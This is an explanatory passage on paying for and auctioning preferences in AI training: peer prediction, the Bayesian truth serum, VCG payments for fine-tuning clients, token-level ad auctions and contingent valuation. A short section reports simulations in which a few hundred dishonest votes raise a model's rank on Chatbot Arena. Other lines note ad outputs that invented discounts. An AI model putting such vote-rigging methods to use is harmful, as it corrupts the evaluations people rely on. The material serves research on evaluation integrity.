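When there is no correct answer to check against, a developer can compare labelers' answers. The simplest method is to pay people for matching someone else's answer, as with the CardinalPrefs labelers' bonuses, but this can give people with minority views a reason to lie.

Labelers might believe that either 10% or 40% of people prefer response B to response A, with both equally likely. A person who prefers B treats their own taste as evidence and, by Bayes' rule, gives the 40% figure a probability of 0.8, so they expect 34% of other people to prefer B. A person who prefers A gives the 40% figure a probability of 0.4 and expects 22% of others to prefer B. If matching another labeler pays $1, the person who prefers B expects to earn 34 cents by answering truthfully and 66 cents by saying A.

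Peer prediction methods try to fix this by paying for answers that contain information about what others will say. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the original version, published in 2005, which pays people based on how well their answer predicts a randomly chosen peer's. In the example, an answer of B would count as a forecast that the peer has a 34% chance of preferring B, and an answer of A as a forecast of a 22% chance. With a suitable rule for scoring forecasts, labelers earn the most by answering truthfully, provided that everyone else is honest and the developer knows what labelers believed beforehand. However, they could earn at least as much if everyone agreed to give the same meaningless answer.

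The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know people's beliefs. It asks labelers which response they prefer and what share of others will prefer each one. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share giving this answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

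A second payment rewards accurate predictions. The table shows the first score in the same example, assuming that everyone else is honest.

| Answer | Score if 40% prefer B | Score if 10% prefer B | Average expected by someone who prefers A | Average expected by someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.42 | −0.83 | −0.33 | 0.17 |

Both groups of labelers now expect to score highest by answering honestly. People who prefer B expect it to be more popular than others realise, so they expect B to score well even though it is the minority view. But the method relies on labelers sharing the same initial beliefs and reasoning carefully about them, and it adds a second question to every comparison.

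Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment that needs only ordinary comparisons. Suppose Ann compares A with B, Ben compares a third response, C, with B, and Cara compares C with A. If Ann picks A, she earns $2 when Ben says C beats B and Cara says A beats C, since both answers suggest A is better than B. She loses $2 when both say the opposite, and otherwise earns nothing. If Ann prefers A, she might expect C to beat B 60% of the time and to beat A 40% of the time. Picking A then earns her 40 cents on average, and picking B loses her 40 cents. If everyone always picks the first response shown, they all earn nothing.

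A newer method, from *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), asks labelers to rank several responses and pays each labeler for every pair that the labeler and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. Four responses make six pairs, so at 10 cents a pair a labeler could earn up to 60 cents. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that, if others are honest, an honest ranking gives a labeler at least as good a chance as any false one of earning 10 cents or more, 20 cents or more, and so on. Honesty is therefore the best choice even for people who dislike taking risks.

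This resembles the matching payments that punished minority views, but it works under the paper's assumptions that labelers don't know in advance which responses will be popular and that they all perceive the same underlying order, with some noise. A labeler's own preference is then the best available guide to other people's. *Carrot and Stick* makes similar assumptions. They are reasonable when labelers judge which of two summaries is clearer, but they fail when a labeler knows that most people disagree with them, as often happens with political questions. Both methods could then reward labelers for hiding a minority view.

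The researchers tested both methods on existing preference data, including people's rankings of sushi, and calculated that honest answers would generally have earned more than false ones. These calculations can't show whether the payments would change how labelers behave. Other recent work applies the idea to AI models instead of paying people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum to reduce their flattery.

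### Evidence of real misreporting

Hao and Duan cite studies in which a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied on screening questions to qualify for better-paid tasks. They claimed to have experience, devices or demographic characteristics that they didn't have. This affects whose preferences a dataset represents, but these workers were trying to get jobs, not to change a model.

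None of the research described here measured a case of paid labelers lying about their preferences to steer a model. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a strategic answer looks just like an honest minority opinion. Retesting wouldn't expose it either, since honest people change their answers and a determined liar can stay consistent.

The closest measurements come from public leaderboards such as Arena, where companies benefit from a high rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also simulated a leaderboard and found that an attacker could raise a low-ranked model with a small share of the total votes. Both studies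 show that rigging is possible, but neither shows that it has happened.

Rankings can be fragile even when voters are honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest on Arena and on leaderboards for other tasks. Proposed defences against rigging include requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns.

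Paid labelers have less reason to cheat than a company trying to promote its model, and employers can check who they are. But each labeler may have far more influence than a single voter. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, so the average labeler would have supplied about 2.5% of the data. A developer can measure a labeler's influence by retraining the reward model without that person's answers and seeing how much its scores change. A large change would be a good reason to look at the answers more closely, though the labeler could just be the only one who held a particular view.

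## Payments and auctions over what a model says

A developer who knows how much each person's answers change the result can also charge for the change. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out how to do this between 1961 and 1973. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) scheme, people state in dollars how much they value each outcome, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total. Each person then pays the amount the others lost because that person took part.

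### Paying for changing the result

Suppose X would pay $5 to have a model give response A instead of response B, while Y would pay $3 and Z would pay $4 to have it give B. B wins by $7 to $5. Without Y, A would have won by $5 to $4, and X and Z would have been $1 better off in total, so Y pays $1. Without Z, A would have won by $5 to $3, so Z pays $2. X pays nothing, because B wins with or without X.

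None of them can gain by lying. Y owes $1 whether Y claims $3 or $300. Y can avoid paying only by claiming less than $1, but then A wins and Y loses something worth $3. X can make A win by claiming more than $7, but then owes $7 for a result worth $5.

In general, if person $j$ values outcome $a$ at $v_j(a)$ and $a^*$ is the winning outcome, person $i$ pays

$$p_i=\max_a\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a^*)$$

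The first term is the highest total value the others could have had without person $i$, so person $i$'s report can't affect it. After paying, person $i$ is left with the total value of $a^*$ to everyone, minus that fixed amount. Each person therefore does best when the organiser finds the outcome with the highest true total, and an honest report helps the organiser find it. A Vickrey auction is the special case with one item for sale, where the winner pays the second-highest bid because that is the value the others lose.

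The guarantee covers only people who act alone. If Y and Z both claim $6, B would still win if either one were left out, so neither pays anything. The $3 also has to leave the group, because sharing it among X, Y and Z would usually give them a new reason to change their reports.

### Charging several clients for one model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt VCG payments to a company that fine-tunes one model for several paying clients, such as departments of a business or hospitals in the same city. Each client $i$ reports how many people it represents, $w_i$, and a reward model $r_i$ that scores responses. The company then trains the policy that maximises

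$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the usual RLHF objective with the clients' rewards added together. (The theory also allows other penalties for moving away from the starting model.)

Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, clients can nearly always gain by misreporting. For example, a client that puts some value on its least favourite response gains by claiming to value it less. Suppose a clinic and a hospital, each counted as one person, share a model that explains test results. The clinic values a plain explanation at 1 and a technical one at 0.5, while the hospital values them at 0.2 and 1. The starting model gives each kind half the time, and $\beta=0.1$.

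If everyone reports honestly, plain explanations have a total value of 1.2 and technical ones 1.5, so the trained model gives technical explanations about 95% of the time. If the clinic claims that technical explanations are worthless, their total value falls to 1.0, and the model gives plain explanations 88% of the time.

To set the clinic's payment, the company compares the final model with the one it would have trained without the clinic. It scores both by the hospital's reward minus the KL penalty, and the clinic pays the difference.

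| | Clinic is honest | Clinic exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plain explanations | 5% | 88% |
| Value to the clinic | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Value to the hospital | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Clinic's payment | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Clinic's value after paying | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Exaggerating gains the clinic 0.42 in value but adds 0.65 to its bill. Sun and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy can differ from this one only by a charge that doesn't depend on the client's own report. The method needs an objective that adds up the clients' values, so it doesn't extend to MaxMin-RLHF's goal of protecting whoever is worst off.

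If errors in the reward models make the scores the company uses differ from a client's reported scores by at most $\varepsilon$ on any response, the client can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by lying. With an error of 0.02, a client with five people ($w_i = 5$) could gain at most 0.2, out of a maximum possible value of 5.

The extra computation is a bigger obstacle, since calculating exact payments for ten clients takes ten extra training runs. The company could instead use versions of the model saved during the main run, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty. It could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative payments.

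Sun and colleagues tried the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model, with two simulated clients at a time. In one task, one client wanted harmless responses and the other humorous ones. In the other task, one wanted high-quality summaries and the other faithful ones. A client could overstate its size or exaggerate how far its scores differed from the other client's. Both lies benefited the client when it didn't have to pay, but honesty left it best off when it did.

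The theory guarantees this result when the company picks the best model from a fixed set, as it did here by choosing among mixtures of two trained models. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive to lie exists in a realistic training setup, but not how real clients would respond to the charges. One version of the theory scales rewards so that every client's favourite response is worth 1 per person, and treats a unit of reward as a unit of money. Under these assumptions, a hospital that asks about drug doses has no more at stake per person than one that asks for newsletter headlines.

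Clients may find it hard to state values in money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) calculates VCG payments from pairwise comparisons. In its example, an electricity company asks households which of two changes to their energy use they would prefer, estimates how much each change would cost them, and pays them based on those estimates. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

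For this to work, Landolt and colleagues have to assume that the company knows how much each household wavers when two options differ by a dollar. Otherwise, the company couldn't tell a household that often changes its mind from one that hardly cares. The researchers tested the method on a simulated electricity market, not on language models.

### Bidding on the next word

In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), the bidders are advertisers who share a space on a web page or in a chatbot's reply. Each advertiser supplies a language model that writes the ad it would like, along with a single bid. The auction writes a joint ad one token at a time. At each step, every advertiser's model gives a probability $p_i(t)$ for each possible next token $t$, and the auction averages these probabilities in proportion to the bids $b_i$:

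$$q(t)=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i(t)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

It then draws a token from $q$, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose an airline's model would always output "Fly" as the next word, a resort's model would always output "Stay", and each company bids 2 cents. The auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Fly" if the number is below the airline's share of the bids, which is 0.5. If the number is 0.2, the airline would still have won with a bid of just over 0.5 cents, so it pays 0.5 cents. If the number is 0.4, it pays 1.33 cents. If the number is 0.7, the resort's word appears and the airline pays nothing.

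As in a Vickrey auction, the price is the lowest bid that would have won. The airline pays 0.39 cents per word on average, which follows from the general formula. Novikov writes it with the sign that keeps the payment from being negative:

$$z_i=\frac12\int_0^{b_i}\Big[\|q(b')-p_i\|_1-\|q(b_i)-p_i\|_1\Big]\,db'$$

Here $q(b')$ is the average that would result if advertiser $i$ bid $b'$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. An advertiser pays more when its bid moves the text further towards what its own model would write.

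Dütting and colleagues assume only that advertisers prefer word probabilities that are clearly closer to their own model's, not that they can put a dollar value on every wording. For example, an advertiser whose model gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40% prefers 70/30 to 80/20. But it could prefer either 80/20 or 50/50, because they lie on opposite sides of 60/40.

Under this assumption, a higher bid always moves the weighted average toward what the advertiser wants. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which matches what RLHF would produce from the advertisers' combined rewards, doesn't have this property. In one example, two advertisers both want a certain word to appear half the time but disagree about the alternatives. If they bid equally, the word appears 56% of the time, whereas it would appear half the time if only one of them bid.

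The researchers demonstrated the auction, in which advertisers bid but the ads' readers don't, using a version of Google's Bard with prompts for two invented companies, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. When they averaged probabilities, the ads mentioned both companies at every setting they tried with the airline's share of the bids between 40% and 75%. When they averaged logarithms, both companies appeared only at 45% and 50%. Ads for two competing hotels named one hotel at a time, although averaging probabilities when bids were nearly equal produced a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder. Several ads also promised discounts that weren't in the prompts, such as 20% off all flights.

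Both schemes suit their intended bidders. Advertisers have budgets and can estimate what a customer is worth, and Sun's clients agree on their core values and differ mainly in emphasis. Neither group of researchers proposes that the public bid on how a model treats contested subjects. Even for ordinary feedback, Hao and Duan point out that paying mobile users for each query is expensive to administer.

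### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Companies may also have language models bid for them, and the same model can rank two outcomes differently under different prompts. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), argues that this makes VCG payments fail, because there is always some set of prompts under which a model would gain by reporting the preferences it would have had under another prompt.

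The proof doesn't work because it reverses the sign of the payment. The reversed rule would reward people for harming others. In the earlier example, X could claim that A was worth $8, get A, and receive $7 for what Y and Z lost.

When the payments have their usual sign, a model can't gain by reporting the preferences it would have under another prompt. Suppose its current prompt makes it value A over B by $5, and A wins when it reports honestly. The other bidders' combined preference for B is then at most $5, because otherwise B would have won. Misreporting could make B win, but the model would lose $5 in value and save at most $5 in payments.

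No payment can determine which prompt represents the person. If an airline's model values a mention at $5 when told to maximise bookings and $2 when told to protect the brand, VCG payments encourage it to bid honestly under either prompt, but they don't settle which prompt the airline should have written. Guo notes that the claimed failure would occur only for some prompts and, using four models from 2023 and 2024, estimates that prompts reversed a model's preference 1.5% to 3.1% of the time.

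A language model may also fail to bid honestly even when honesty is in its interest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested models in a sealed-bid VCG auction and found that some bid more truthfully than others.

### Whose dollars count

Auctions over contested values raise a different problem, because bids depend on how much money people have as well as how much they care. In the running example, if everyone would pay $1 per unit of utility, the sixty bid $1 each for A and the forty bid $3 each for B, so B wins, $120 to $60.

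Now suppose that the forty are poorer and can spend only a third as much per unit of utility as the sixty. They bid $1 each, and A wins by $60 to $40, although B would still give people twice as much total utility. A wins whenever the forty can spend less than half as much per unit as the sixty. Everyone in this auction bids honestly, so making a procedure strategyproof doesn't prevent this outcome.

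VCG payments also give people little incentive to bid honestly in a group of this size. Whichever response wins, removing any one person leaves the result unchanged, so nobody pays anything. Honesty is still a best strategy, but a careless or exaggerated bid costs nothing either. When the forty can afford their full bids, the sixty could agree to claim $10 each. A would then win by $600 to $120, and the sixty would still pay nothing.

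### Putting a price on an oil spill

Economists have spent decades pricing things that many people care about but few people buy. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a public program, such as one that prevents oil spills, and ask people what they would pay for it. Part of the total is passive-use value, the amount people would pay to protect a place they never expect to visit.

The best-known case followed the *Exxon Valdez* tanker accident of March 1989, which released 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. The state commissioned a survey to support its legal claim. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes how the questionnaire was developed over 18 months, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a national sample of households for about 40 minutes each. They spent almost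 half that time explaining the damage and a program that would prevent a similar spill. Finally, they asked whether the person would vote for the program if it cost the household a stated amount in a one-time tax.

This yes-or-no format gives people little reason to misreport. If the government could really impose the tax, people could do no better than vote yes when they thought the program was worth the price and no when they didn't. A follow-up question at a higher or lower price makes the estimate of the program's value more precise, but it also tends to lower that estimate and weakens the incentive to answer truthfully.

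When Carson and colleagues had two equally good options, they chose the one that would give the lower estimate. For instance, they counted "don't know" as a no and didn't show anyone pictures of oiled birds. They still estimated that preventing another such spill was worth about $3 billion, or roughly $30 per household. A separate estimate of lost recreation alone came to about $4 million. Exxon saw the survey results and settled before trial.

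The case started a fierce argument among economists, and the oil company sponsored some of the criticism. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for future spills, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess the method.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several criticisms of contingent valuation compelling. Besides hypothetical bias, they worried that people's answers hardly depended on how much they would get. In one study, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. In another, people said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

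Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Bad wording may explain part of it, because the bird study described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, which could sound like the same small problem. But people may also have been paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Labelers who behave the same way might offer $5 to correct a medical error whether it affects a few users or millions.

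Arrow and colleagues also doubted that people were considering everything else they might have to pay for. Someone might sincerely offer $50 to prevent one kind of environmental damage but be unable to afford $50 for every kind. The panel still concluded that surveys could provide useful evidence for damage claims if they followed strict guidelines, most of which the Alaska survey already met.

Researchers gave the Alaska questionnaire to a new national sample two years after the first and got nearly the same distribution of answers. This is good evidence that the average is stable, but it doesn't show whether individuals would repeat their answers.

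The dispute resumed in 2012, after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The economist Jerry Hausman argued that having no number was better than having one from contingent valuation. Richard Carson replied that in most studies that test for scope, people will pay more to get more. Hausman's side considered this too easy a test, because the amounts should also add up. If people would pay $10 for one program and another $6 to add a second, they should pay $16 for both. Few studies had checked this.

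Answers also depend on whether people are asked what they would pay or what they would accept as compensation. The NOAA panel noted that, for damage already done, the correct measure is the least people would accept. Researchers instead ask what people would pay, partly because questions about compensation can produce unrealistically high answers. The difference can be large for people with little money, because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Asking the forty what they would pay for B assumes that they aren't already entitled to it.

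### Values people refuse to price

Some people refuse to name a price, perhaps because they believe that the polluter should pay or that nobody should have to buy clean water. Researchers call these protest answers and often exclude them. Suppose 60 of 100 people would pay $10, 20 don't care and would pay nothing, and 20 refuse to name a price. The average is $6 if the refusals count as zero and $7.50 if they are left out. Neither figure reflects how much the protesters care, which may be more than anyone else does.

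Offering money can also make people less willing to compromise. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility nearby. About 51% said yes. When the researchers added that the government would pay residents every year, support fell to about 25%.

Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary benefits. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented Israeli settlers and Palestinians with imaginary peace deals that required concessions such as giving up land or the right of refugees to return. Among people who considered the issue sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession from the other side, such as an apology, reduced opposition. A later study in Iran found a similar reaction to material offers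 among the minority who saw the country's nuclear program as sacred. The deals were hypothetical, so people who objected to them might still accept some real offers.

Trading may also make people behave less morally. In an experiment that Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in 2013, participants could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse be killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. About 46% took the money when they decided alone. When a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse's life, 72% of sellers agreed to a price of €10 or less.

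Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced this pattern but attributed it to repetition. Market participants had made the decision repeatedly, while people deciding alone had made it once, and repeating the decision lowered moral standards even without a market. In a larger project, 45 research teams each designed their own experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. Across about 18,000 participants, they found a small negative effect on moral behavior that varied considerably with the design. The evidence that markets themselves corrupt people is therefore weak. The stronger objection to pricing contested values is that some people won't take part on those terms.

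### Equal budgets, compensation and private choices

One reply to these objections from people who favour markets is to replace dollars with equal budgets of tokens, as quadratic voting does. This removes the advantage of wealth, but the forty could still lose if they cared more than the sixty about every issue on the ballot.

An organiser could still take bids in dollars but give poorer people's bids more weight. If each dollar from the forty counts three times, B wins again by 120 to 60. VCG payments can still make honest bidding the best strategy, as long as the weights don't depend on the bids. But the organiser would need reliable information about people's wealth, and people would have a reason to look poorer than they are.

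Another possibility is to choose A and compensate the forty. If each of the sixty pays 80 cents, each of the forty can receive $1.20. Since a dollar is worth 3 units of utility to the forty, they gain 3.6 units from the money and lose 3 from not getting B. The sixty gain 1 unit from A and give up 0.8. Everyone is better off than under B, which is a good argument for using dollars even when people have unequal incomes.

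VCG payments don't compensate anyone for their losses. Paying people according to the losses they claim would give them a reason to exaggerate. Compensation also fails for anyone who considers the value at stake sacred. Novikov cites research finding that when money matters more to some people than to others, the best system may include rationing, so that price alone doesn't decide who gets what.

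Markets have fewer problems when each person can have a different result. Someone who likes long responses can pay for a model that writes them, and this doesn't affect someone who likes short ones. A developer then hardly needs an auction, because it can offer several versions and let people choose. Like personalisation, offering several versions doesn't help with rules that affect other people, such as those on political persuasion or dangerous instructions.

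### Betting on consequences

Prediction markets also use prices, but they measure what people expect rather than what they want. Suppose a contract pays $1 if complaints about a model fall by half after an update. If it trades at 60 cents, traders think there is roughly a 60% chance of that drop. Someone who hopes the update works but thinks it has only a 30% chance should sell at that price. With a single forecaster, a developer can get the same kind of information from a scoring rule like those in peer prediction.

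The economist Robin Hanson has proposed combining such markets with voting. People would vote on a measure of success, and traders would bet on how well each of two policies would do by it. The organiser would adopt the policy with the better forecast and cancel all bets on the other. The forecasts could mislead. For example, if traders expected a developer to release an update only when other tests had gone well, the price of bets on that update would partly reflect those tests.

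This arrangement could settle disagreements about facts, such as whether a stricter model would prevent harm or just annoy its users, but not the disagreement between the sixty and the forty. If people voted to measure success by the share of users who get the response they prefer, traders would forecast 60% for A and 40% for B, and A would win. If they voted for total utility instead, and somebody found a way to measure it, B would win with the same users and equally accurate forecasts.
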